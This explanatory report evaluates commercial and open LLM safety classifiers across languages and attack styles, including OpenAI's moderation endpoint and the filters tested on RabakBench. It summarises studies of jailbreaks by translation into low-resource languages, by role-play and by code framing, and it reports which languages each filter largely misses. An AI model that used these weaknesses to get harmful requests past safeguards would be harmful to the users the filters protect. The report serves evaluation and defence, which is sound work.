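# Do Commercial LLM Safety Classifiers Work Across Languages and Attack Styles?

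## What a safety classifier does and how its transfer is measured

A safety classifier is a model that checks whether a prompt to a large language model (LLM), or the LLM's response, breaks a content policy. It outputs a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Companies that sell access to LLMs also offer such classifiers. Developers who build chatbots or writing tools use them to block messages, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer, or act against an account. Most of these classifiers were trained largely on English text, but users write in many other languages, and some disguise harmful requests. Transfer is the extent to which performance measured on one kind of input, such as plain English, holds on another, such as Swahili or a role-play.

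### Before the model, after it, or both

A developer can use a safety classifier to check the user's prompt, the LLM's answer, or both. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the arrangement with both checks as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). The inner filter checks the prompt P, the LLM answers if the prompt passes, and the outer filter checks the answer. Harmful text reaches the user only if both filters fail. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the LLM spends any computation on it, but the filter has to classify the request from the user's wording alone. The outer filter classifies the answer itself, however the prompt was worded.

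Many classifiers are themselves language models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how these produce a score. The classifier generates a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with a category of harm. It computes a raw value for each candidate word, s for "safe" and u for "unsafe". The score is exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u)), a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any item that scores above it.

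A flag does not block anything by itself. OpenAI's guide for developers explains that one request can return an answer together with moderation scores for the input and the output. The LLM still generates its answer as usual, and the developer's software must act on the scores. If the answer is streamed to the user, the scores arrive only after the LLM has finished generating it.

### Refusal is a separate mechanism

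LLMs also refuse many harmful requests without a classifier, because their developers trained them to. A jailbreak prompt is worded so that a model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. A classifier may still flag the exchange when a jailbreak works, and a model may still refuse a prompt that the classifier misses.

Xin and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and how often classifiers flagged them, using the same prompts. One attack, from a family that adapts its wording to the target, drew harmful answers from the small open model Mistral-7B on 99% of requests. OpenAI's moderation service flagged all of those prompts, so a product that used the service to block flagged prompts would have stopped the attack completely. Another attack, which recasts requests as programming tasks, succeeded only 12% of the time against Vicuna-7B, also a small open model, and OpenAI's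 service flagged 2% of its prompts.

Flag counts can also mislead because a flagged answer is not always harmful. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content.

### Moderation services and guard models

Safety classifiers are either moderation services or guard models. Customers call a moderation service through a company's API and have no access to its weights. Developers build a guard model from a language model and release its weights for download; Meta's Llama Guard series is the best known. Researchers can run a guard model on their own machines, keep the version fixed and inspect the scores, so most of the research is on guard models. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and excluded moderation services, reasoning that a service's scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

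Results on guard models are therefore only indirect evidence about services. The two may be built in similar ways, so a weakness found in several guard models is worth looking for in a service. But their training data, policies and default thresholds can all differ, and a provider can change its service without customers doing anything. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, and that custom rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Guard models and services can also perform very differently even on plainly worded prompts. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 96% of 417 such harmful prompts and OpenAI's service flagged 77%, with almost the same rate of false alarms on 417 harmless prompts (6% and 5%).

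### Reading the numbers

In an invented example, a test set holds 100 harmful and 100 harmless items in English, and the same 200 items in another language, B. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful English items and 5 of the harmless ones at the threshold its maker chose. At the same threshold, it flags 40 of the harmful items and 2 of the harmless ones in language B.

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which is 0.90 in English and 0.40 in B. Some papers call it the detection rate or the defence success rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, which is 0.05 in English and 0.02 in B. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 90 of 95 in English and 40 of 42 in B, both of which round to 0.95. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.92 in English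 and 0.56 in B.

The fall to 0.56 has two possible causes, which call for different fixes. Every item in B may score lower than its English version, while harmful items still score above harmless ones. In that case, lowering the threshold restores most of what was lost. Alternatively, harmful and harmless items may be mixed together below the original threshold, so lowering it catches more harmful items only by also flagging many harmless ones.

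| Case (invented) | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original threshold | 90 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| B, original threshold | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| B, lower threshold, order intact | 88 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| B, lower threshold, order lost | 70 | 45 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

F1 rises even in the bottom row, where the classifier flags nearly half of all harmless items, which is a reason to distrust F1 on its own. In an extreme case from Xin and colleagues' test, Meta's PromptGuard classifier flagged practically every prompt, harmful or not, and still had an F1 of 0.67.

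*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, helps distinguish the two causes. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. AUPRC is 1 if every harmful item scores above every harmless one, and roughly the share of harmful items in the set, here 0.5, if the scores carry no information. If AUPRC in language B stays close to the English figure while F1 at the fixed threshold falls sharply, the problem is the threshold. If both fall, the classifier is worse at separating harmful from harmless items in language B.

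Precision and F1 also depend on the share of traffic that is harmful, which is far below half in real use. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that about 7% of messages in a sample from a public chatbot were toxic. At that rate, 1,000 English messages would contain 71 harmful ones. The invented classifier would flag 64 of them, along with 46 of the 929 harmless ones, so its precision would be 0.58 instead of 0.95 even though the classifier had not changed. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the share of harmful messages in this way, so they are safer to compare across studies.

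*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tests how often a threshold set on English fails in other languages, using tasks unrelated to safety. The threshold had to keep errors to 5% of the items the system decided for itself. The English threshold exceeded that limit in 12 of 51 languages on a set of voice-assistant commands, and in all 15 languages on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Fitting a separate threshold for each language did not reliably fix this. With about 83 tuning items per language, those thresholds exceeded the limit in 47% of trials on the voice commands.

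More labels help, and for news and tweets in African languages, *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) estimates that 100 to 200 labelled examples are needed per language, provided that they come from the traffic the system will handle. When the examples came from a dataset's official development set instead of a random draw, the share of Moroccan Arabic items for which the method's guarantee held fell from 0.90 to 0.80. The labels are a modest expense for a company with customers in fifty languages, but a small developer who calls somebody else's service may be unable to get them.

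Some classifiers are hard to adjust by moving the threshold because their scores cluster near the extremes. Liu and colleagues found that several guard models, including Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, whether or not they were correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of scores were zero or one for a text and image guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

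### Why English training carries over, and why it may not

A classifier trained on English examples can work in languages absent from its training because multilingual language models tend to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity in *OMNIGUARD*, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. At each layer, they took the average similarity between the model's representations of English sentences and their translations, and subtracted the average for pairs that were not translations. The difference peaked at layer 57 of 81. They then trained a small harm classifier on the representations from that layer, using examples in half of their languages. It was 86% accurate across 53 natural languages. When artificial encodings of English were also counted as languages, it was 85% accurate overall and 82% accurate on the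 languages absent from its training.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) ran a more direct comparison. A classifier trained only on Hindi reached an F1 of 83.9 (out of 100) in Assamese, and one trained on Assamese reached 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi, 86.1 to 85.6. Training on one language can evidently transfer well to a related one, at least on test sets machine-translated from English, where translation errors can obscure the result.

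Transfer is weaker in languages that the underlying model handles poorly. Verma and colleagues found that an LLM's ability to detect harm in a language generally rose and fell with its ability to tell positive from negative film reviews in that language. The usual cause of poor performance is too little training text, but the way a model splits words also contributes. Language models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary drawn mainly from larger languages can break a word in a smaller one into many fragments that mean little by themselves. Bansal and Mishra attribute their weak results in Icelandic, whose words take many forms, to this fragmentation. Their smaller model averaged an F1 of 78.5 in Icelandic, compared with 82.9 in Galician and 83.7 in English.

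Local idiom transfers less easily between languages. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) gives the example of "uso", a word with insulting connotations only in Basque. A classifier could not learn to flag it from English or Spanish examples, however many were used in training.

Communities also differ in what they mean by "harmful". *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found schemes with anywhere from one to 44 categories of harm, and disagreement between cultures, especially over political and religious content. A new threshold cannot fix this, because the classifier is correctly ranking items by labels that reflect a policy local readers do not share. The larger of Bansal and Mishra's models had average scores between 83 and 86 on translated tests in eleven low-resource languages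 (those with little text available for training), but it scored 57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test set whose labels follow regional norms.

### Three changes of input

Most confusion in this field comes from tests that alter several things at once. It helps to keep three changes apart.

Changing the language means translating the request, for example into Thai, without changing its meaning. This category also includes code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one utterance.

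Rewording changes a request's phrasing but not its language, and it isn't intended to deceive. A harmful request can be phrased as a polite question with none of the words a classifier associates with harm, while a harmless request can contain many of them. Xin and colleagues list false alarms on requests about the history of bomb technology and a poem on the Holocaust. Tests of rewording need both kinds of request, because a classifier that reacts to vocabulary will miss politely worded harmful requests and flag harmless ones that contain alarming words.

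Researchers group the phrasings people use to get harmful requests past a safeguard into attack styles, such as role-play, professional framing and requests written as code. A Bengali speaker with an ordinary question is not trying to evade the safeguard, but an attacker is, and can try again after a failure. An average over a fixed list of attacks may therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do.

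### The tests of 2023, and since

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested accidental and deliberate jailbreaks separately. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 315 harmful English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine languages. With plain prompts, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 0.6% of the time in English, 4.3% on average in three high-resource languages and 14.9% in three low-resource ones. When they added a published jailbreak instruction in English, the rate rose to 72% for English prompts and averaged 81% for the other languages. Language therefore made a much larger relative difference to plain requests than to those with the jailbreak instruction. A test that only combines translation with a jailbreak, without also testing plain translations, can't show which change caused the unsafe answers.

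The better-known figure from that year is the 79% attack success rate in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). The study machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. GPT-4 complied with under 1% in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four low-resource languages, so it describes an attacker who tries all four, not someone who uses only Zulu. Both studies included Bengali and found similar rates of harmful answers from GPT-4, 13.3% for Yong and colleagues' prompts and 12.7% for Deng and colleagues', despite using different requests and translation methods. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as a mid-resource language and Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource, so averages by "resource level" may group languages differently from paper to paper.

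Both studies tested the refusals of an LLM. Neither measured a safety classifier, though people often cite them as if they had.

Lin and colleagues tested how classifiers handle a change of setting within English. For ToxicChat, they labelled 10,166 messages that users had sent to a public Vicuna demo in the spring of 2023. Earlier toxicity datasets came mostly from social media, where people state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, Google's toxicity service, flagged 2.7% at its recommended threshold of 0.7. Most of the messages they flagged were toxic, with a precision of 84% for OpenAI's service and 91% for Perspective. The services may have missed some of the toxic messages because the researchers labelled by a definition of undesired content from a 2019 paper, not by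 the companies' policies. But a small language model that the researchers trained on six older datasets combined reached an F1 of only 43, while the same model trained on ToxicChat's own messages reached 72. Training on ToxicChat instead of the older datasets also raised the model's recall on the set's jailbreak prompts from 5% to 84%.

Perspective's scores also illustrate the threshold problem. Lin and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.04, much lower than the recommended threshold, to set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless. In their trial it missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages, so the ranking held information that was lost at the recommended threshold. But a developer who blocked every message above this cut-off would have blocked 2,931 of the first 7,599 messages, or 39%.

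The 2023 recall figure describes a predecessor of OpenAI's current moderation model, which accepts images as well as text. Developers of guard models now claim to support far more languages. Bansal and Mishra list 8 for Llama Guard 3, 17 for the academic model PolyGuard, and 100 for their own model. Measured accuracy has also risen. On six multilingual test sets, Verma and colleagues found an average accuracy of 49% for the first Llama Guard, 57% for the third and 83% for PolyGuard. However, newer models may have been trained on published test items, which would inflate their scores.

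Research has grown too, mostly on LLMs' responses. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 33 of 42 studies assessed only the response and 3 only the prompt. Prompt checks, which a translated or disguised request meets first, have therefore received the least attention. Only 30% of the datasets are documented as containing adversarial examples. 90% of the datasets include at least one of the best-resourced languages, but only 8% include any language from the group with virtually no digital text.

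## OpenAI's Moderation endpoint and its forty-language test

OpenAI has run a free moderation service, the Moderation endpoint, since 2022. OpenAI trained the first model almost entirely on English text. It says the current model, released in September 2024, is much better in other languages, citing its own test in forty languages.

### Building the 2022 model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how researchers at OpenAI built the classifier. They started with a taxonomy of the content it should flag: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided the first three by severity, so that a call to kill the members of a group counts as worse than a claim that they are dishonest. The taxonomy also covers content it should not flag, such as sex education and hate speech quoted for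 commentary. To build the classifier, they took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight small networks. Each network scores one category: the five main ones, plus sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

Harmful text is hard to collect because it is rare in ordinary use. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or one such threat in almost 6,000 prompts. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which examples people label next. They drew a large random sample of customer traffic, masked personal information and scored every item. They sent annotators some items chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. They then added the newly labeled items to the training data, trained a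 new model and repeated the process. In a three-round trial, about 40% of the items selected by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random.

Active learning could keep improving a classifier in languages it already handles while adding little in others. If the current model gives a threat in Telugu a score near zero, the threat is neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so it can reach an annotator only through the random draw. Markov and colleagues reweighted their samples to make them more varied in "certain metadata", but they do not say whether that included language.

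OpenAI's team also used synthetic data. They found few public examples of self-harm content, so they had GPT-3 write posts from templates to get started. They used templates again to correct a bias in an early version, which had classified the phrase "black women" by itself as hateful. The new examples paired insults with demographic groups in some sentences and with objects in others, so that neither the insult nor the group was enough by itself to indicate hate. Adding 69,000 of these to the public training data raised AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance fell when the team added a noisy synthetic batch twice the size of its labelled training set.

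Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic made a much larger difference, raising AUPRC on customer traffic to 0.843 for hateful content and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm. The team also tried adapting the model to unlabelled traffic. This raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when the model had only public data, but from 0.621 to just 0.632 when it also had labelled traffic. If the same holds across languages, a classifier needs labelled traffic in each language it is meant to cover, or at least in a closely related one.

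Only about 5% of the 2022 model's training samples were in languages other than English. Because most customer traffic was in English, Markov and colleagues had "not yet rigorously evaluated or optimized performance on non-English text". They thought that better support would take more data and possibly changes to the way the model splits words. They also reported that the model was weak on typos and adversarial inputs, and that much of their data came from a US-centric context. The launch announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), said that OpenAI had trained the endpoint to perform robustly across a range of applications. It did not mention languages or any of these limitations.

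### The 2024 upgrade

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced omni-moderation, a classifier built on GPT-4o. It accepts images and adds two categories for text only. "Illicit" covers advice on how to commit wrongdoing, such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent" covers such advice when violence is involved. Earlier models had no category for this advice, so some of the low recall that researchers measured before the upgrade may reflect OpenAI's choice of what to detect as well as the model's ability to detect it.

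OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor, text-moderation-007, in forty languages, using weighted AUPRC on an internal test set it calls its "hard multilingual eval set". The new model improved on the old one by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages, which must mean 39 of the 40. For low-resource languages "like Khmer or Swati" the improvement was 70%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). In ten languages (English, Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian), the new model scored higher than the old one had in English.

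A gain in 39 of 40 languages is good evidence that the upgrade helped broadly, even though OpenAI ran the test itself. It is much weaker evidence that the service works well in any particular language.

### Large multiples and low starting points

The percentages and multiples all compare the new model with the old one, so they don't show how the new model's performance in each language compares with its performance in English. In an invented example, AUPRC rises from 0.70 to 0.85 in English and from 0.10 to 0.64 in language C. The score improves by a factor of 6.4 in C and only 1.2 in English, but the new model still does much worse in C than in English, and worse than the old model did in English.

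The real multiples limit how good the old model can have been. AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so if Telugu improved 6.4 times, the old score was at most 1/6.4, or about 0.16. The same calculation gives at most 0.18 for Bengali and 0.22 for Marathi. AUPRC is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall, so on this test an average of at least 84% of what the old model flagged in Telugu would have been harmless. Lowering the threshold could not have fixed that. Developers with Telugu-speaking users had been relying on a filter that barely worked on difficult text.

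It is harder to tell how well the new model does in Telugu. Telugu, Bengali and Marathi are not on the list of languages that beat the old English score, so they presumably fell short of it, as did most of the languages tested. The nine languages on the list besides English are all major written languages, and all except Chinese use the Latin alphabet.

The overall figure of 42% is ambiguous too. If it were the average of forty separate gains, Telugu, Bengali and Marathi would contribute 34 of the 42 points, and the other 37 languages would have gained less than 9% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 70% gain for low-resource languages. OpenAI more likely averaged each model's scores across languages and then compared the two averages. Languages that already had high scores would then carry more weight, and a language that started near zero could stay there with little effect on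 the overall figure.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle these questions by rerunning the test, because the company has kept the test set private. The announcement omits how many items there were per language, whether native speakers wrote them or OpenAI translated them, and what made them "hard". If OpenAI picked items that the old model had got wrong, that choice would lower the old model's scores and exaggerate the improvement. But hard items also lower the new model's scores, so it may do better on ordinary Telugu messages than on these. Outside researchers have since published scores for the service in Singapore's languages and on translated prompts, and these are a better guide to how it performs in absolute terms.

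### From AUPRC to a flag

Developers could not tell from AUPRC alone how many harmful messages the service flags, even if the score were high in every language, because that number also depends on the threshold. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to start with the service's yes-or-no flag, but OpenAI does not publish the thresholds behind it or the recall at those thresholds in any language.

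OpenAI also says that the new model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they represent the probability that an item breaks the policy. Its developer forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, adds that thresholds should therefore carry over to future models with little change. Thresholds set for the old, uncalibrated model did not carry over to the new one. A developer who replied to the post ran both versions and saw the harassment score rise from 0.46 to 0.89 and the graphic violence score fall from 0.46 to 0.18.

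If scores were calibrated within each language, a score of 0.5 would mean the same in Telugu as in English, which would solve much of the threshold problem. But scores can be right on average and wrong for a language that makes up a small share of the items. Suppose 1,000 items score 0.2, with 950 in English and 50 in Telugu. If 200 of them are harmful, the score is correct for the group as a whole. But if 171 of the harmful items are in English and 29 are in Telugu, a score of 0.2 means an 18% chance of harm in English and a 58% chance in Telugu. OpenAI has not published calibration results by language, so developers can't tell whether this happens.

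### The developer document of June 2026

OpenAI published a fuller account of the model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), almost two years after releasing it. The short document defines the thirteen categories, outlines the training process and includes a table of AUPRC for text. Eight of the categories correspond to those of the 2022 model, for which Markov and colleagues also reported AUPRC on public data.

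| Category | 2022 model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |

The other five are threatening harassment (0.637, the lowest of all thirteen), instructions for self-harm (0.673), violent illicit advice (0.725), other illicit advice (0.747) and stated intent to self-harm (0.826). The categories closest to requests to a chatbot for help with a crime are therefore among the weaker ones. But some of the spread may come from the data, because AUPRC tends to be lower when a category has few harmful examples, even if the classifier separates them from harmless ones equally well.

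The scores for harassment and violence are much higher than in 2022, while those for sexual content and hate have hardly changed. The comparison is only approximate because OpenAI has revised some definitions and doesn't specify which datasets the 2026 scores come from. It names the same public test set in both accounts, but it also used other public datasets. The copy of the test set on Hugging Face, *openai moderation api evaluation*, has labels for only the original eight categories, so OpenAI must have obtained labels for the other five in some other way.

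The test set is also of little use for judging other languages. Another copy, mmathys's *openai-moderation-api-evaluation*, is tagged "English". As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the table therefore mostly describes performance in English.

OpenAI's only statement about other languages, at the end of a passage on fairness and bias, is that the latest update "improved accuracy across forty languages compared to the previous model". OpenAI gives neither the percentages from 2024 nor a table by language. It also does not break down results by attack style, although the 2022 paper had identified adversarial inputs as a weakness. A developer would find no figure for how often the service catches a harmful request phrased as role-play or written in Khmer. Even the evidence on bias is old, a rise from 0.417 to 0.551 that Markov and colleagues measured on an earlier version.

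OpenAI states that its evaluations used datasets available at the release in September 2024 and "do not cover more recent datasets or models". The document therefore contains no evidence on jailbreak prompts devised since then.

### Still the current model

The 2024 model is still in service. In May 2026, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page listed one version, dated 26 September 2024, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records no new text moderation model between that May and early November. The main change in that period came on 4 June, when OpenAI began letting developers request moderation scores together with an LLM's answer. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model separate from the endpoint.

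OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027, but its list of planned shutdowns does not include the moderation model built on GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the earlier text-moderation models in October 2025, so outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison behind the forty-language figures, even with their own test data. They can still test the current moderation model. OpenAI has listed no other version of it since September 2024, so results from 2025 still apply to the current service.

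## Amazon, Microsoft and Google filters in the languages of Singapore

OpenAI's published figures compare its moderation model only with an older one. In 2025, researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested OpenAI's model alongside filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They used text in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Each company's main filter caught roughly half of the harmful items in Singlish. In Tamil, Google's filter caught more than half, OpenAI's about 4% and Amazon's almost none.

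### Lists of supported languages

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells its filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, in two tiers. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only English, French and Spanish for the Classic tier's content filters. AWS added the Standard tier in June 2025 and advertised it for up to 60 languages. The list for that tier now has 84 entries, a few of which are the same language in a second script. AWS marks 17 entries, including Simplified Chinese, as "optimized", meaning that it tuned and tested the filter for that language. It marks the other 67, including Malay and Tamil, as "supported", meaning that it tested the filter but did not tune it.

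Coverage also depends on the feature. Zulu, Hausa, Amharic and romanized Hindi are on the Standard tier's list for denied topics, a feature that blocks subjects the customer names, but not on its list for content filters and prompt attack detection. Word filters, which block particular words, cover only English, French and Spanish.

Microsoft's documentation lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its filter, Azure AI Content Safety. The list includes English and Chinese but not Malay or Tamil. Microsoft advises customers to run their own tests in other languages.

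These lists don't show how many harmful messages a filter catches. "Supported" means only that AWS ran a test, and AWS gives no recall or false-positive rate for any language. The entries are also coarse. AWS lists "English (all locales)" for the Standard tier, but a Singaporean may use English, Malay and Hokkien words in one sentence. AWS strongly recommends that customers test the languages they plan to use, and warns that guardrails are ineffective in unsupported ones.

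### How GovTech built its test

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set, RabakBench, named after a Singlish word for "extreme". It has 1,341 items in Singlish, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for a total of 5,364.

The Singlish items came from three sources. The team took 553 comments from local web forums, made another 495 items from templates (for example, by turning a comment into a question for a chatbot), and generated the last 293 by attacking five classifiers. In each attack, one LLM wrote a candidate item, the target classifier labelled it, and a second LLM suggested how to make the next candidate harder to classify. The team kept the harmful items that the target missed and the harmless ones that it flagged, and a human reviewer removed any that no Singaporean would write.

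Chua and colleagues labelled the items using six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. Six people fluent in Singlish and six LLMs first labelled the same sample of 50 items. The team then left out one person at a time and checked whether each LLM agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person had. They chose the three LLMs that did best (Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and labelled the whole set by majority vote among them. The three had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70 with the human consensus, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but 50 items is a small sample for validating six categories, some with two levels of severity.

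Translation was harder than usual because LLMs tend to clean up abusive text. For each language, professional translators agreed on 20 reference translations, and GPT-4o mini translated the rest using the most similar of these as examples. The team copied the Singlish labels to the translations without relabelling them.

### The scores

Chua and colleagues ran 13 systems on the set. Five were commercial services: the filters from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Google's Perspective and Model Armor. Model Armor screens prompts and responses for cloud customers. The other eight were guard models. The team used default settings. For services that return probabilities, they counted an item as flagged if any relevant category scored at least 0.5.

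*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) scored four of the commercial services on the same items. The table below takes its language scores for Microsoft, Google's Model Armor and OpenAI from that paper, and the rest from Chua and colleagues. *LIONGUARD 2* appears to have swapped the Chinese and Malay headings in its results, since Chua and colleagues' paper and another table in *LIONGUARD 2* both match the opposite order. The table below corrects this.

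| Service | Singlish F1 | Chinese F1 | Malay F1 | Tamil F1 | Average in Chua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| Microsoft | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| OpenAI | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 51.1 |
| Google Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Amazon | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Customers can't judge from a filter's average score how well it works in a particular language. Amazon has the lowest average of all 13 systems, yet in Singlish it does about as well as any of the other commercial services. Tan and colleagues found that Amazon had the highest F1 of the eight systems they compared on BeaverTails, a general English test set. Model Armor has the best average of the five because of its results in Malay and especially Tamil, but it trails Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI in Singlish.

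Microsoft's scores show that a language list is a poor guide to how well a filter works in each language. Microsoft's list of eight languages includes Chinese but not Malay or Tamil. Its filter does about as well in Malay as in Chinese, but its score falls by more than 17 points in Tamil.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Microsoft's Chinese score is 73.6 in Chua and colleagues' paper but 67.0 in Tan and colleagues', on what should be the same items. Chua and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals only about 0.2 points wide, which is implausibly narrow for 1,341 items. If a filter catches half of about 1,000 harmful items, sampling error alone gives its recall a margin of about 3 points either way. Google's average lead over Microsoft is about that size, but OpenAI's drop from 66 in Malay to 7 in Tamil is far too large to be noise.

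Guard models varied just as much. Two recent ones, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, had the highest averages of all 13 systems, at 82.3 and 81.7, though gpt-oss-safeguard had the advantage of receiving RabakBench's own categories as its policy. Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.6, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard about 51, DuoGuard 45.0 and Google's ShieldGemma 31.7. WildGuard, which had averaged 86.1 on English test sets, scored 78.9 in Singlish, 68.8 in Chinese, 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil.

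### From F1 to harmful items caught

The papers give F1 for these tests but not recall, which is what a developer most needs to know. Recall on RabakBench can be estimated from the share of unsafe items. Chua and colleagues labelled 76.6% of the items unsafe, or about 1,027 of the 1,341, so a filter that flagged items at random would have a precision of about 0.766. If a real filter's flags are at least that accurate, its precision P lies between 0.766 and 1. Rearranging the F1 formula gives recall as R = F1 × P / (2P − F1), and substituting the two limits for P gives a range for R.

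| Service | Singlish recall | Chinese recall | Malay recall | Tamil recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 45–53% | 52–62% | 59–72% | 58–70% |
| Microsoft | 49–58% | 50–60% | 49–58% | 32–36% |
| OpenAI | 47–55% | 53–64% | 49–58% | 4% |
| Google Perspective | 23–25% | 34–38% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | 50–59% | 0.3% | 10–11% | 0.3% |

Amazon's filter caught about 3 of the 1,027 harmful items in Chinese and about 3 in Tamil. It did somewhat better in Malay, possibly because Malay uses the Latin alphabet and the translations kept some English or Singlish words that the filter could recognise.

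The same composition makes high F1 scores hard to interpret. A filter that flagged every item would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.766, for an F1 of 86.7. That is higher than the average of any of the 13 systems, including Qwen3Guard. A low F1 score on RabakBench can therefore show that a filter misses most harmful items, but a high score is weak evidence that it can tell harmful items from harmless ones. Model Armor's higher score in Tamil than in Singlish could mean that it detects harm more accurately in the Tamil translations, or that it flags Tamil text more readily whether or not it is harmful.

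### Which Amazon tier?

Chua and colleagues do not state which tier of Amazon's filter they tested, but it was probably the Classic tier. Their scores fit that tier, which covers English, French and Spanish, much better than the Standard tier, which AWS has tuned for Simplified Chinese. They also consulted Amazon's documentation on 7 May 2025, before the Standard tier existed. Once its column headings are corrected, Tan and colleagues' table also lists Amazon's filter as not supporting Chinese or Tamil.

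If this inference is right, the results confirm AWS's warning about unsupported languages but are not evidence about the Standard tier. They still matter to anyone who uses the Classic tier, because the filter returns verdicts even in languages it does not cover. Those verdicts are almost always "harmless", so a customer's logs would show almost no harmful traffic.

### How far the test favours or penalises particular services

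The set includes 293 items (21.8%) generated by attacking five systems: OpenAI's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services, Llama Guard 3, and LionGuard, GovTech's own earlier classifier. At least one of the five had misclassified each of these items, so the set puts the targeted systems at a disadvantage. Neither of Google's services was a target, which may partly explain Model Armor's small lead over Microsoft.

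Leaving out the 293 items would not eliminate the large failures. Even if all of them were harmful and OpenAI's service missed every one in Tamil, excluding them would raise its Tamil recall only from about 4% to about 5%.

Translation quality is a more serious concern for Tamil. Native speakers rated 200 machine translations per language on a scale from 1 to 5. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, both close to the ratings for the professionals' own translations. Tamil averaged 2.49, and the professionals' Tamil translations averaged only 3.30. There were only two Tamil raters, who may have been strict, but Singlish also uses many Hokkien and Malay words that have no direct Tamil equivalent. A threat or insult that lost its force in translation would still carry the label "unsafe", so a filter that reasonably let it pass would be scored as wrong.

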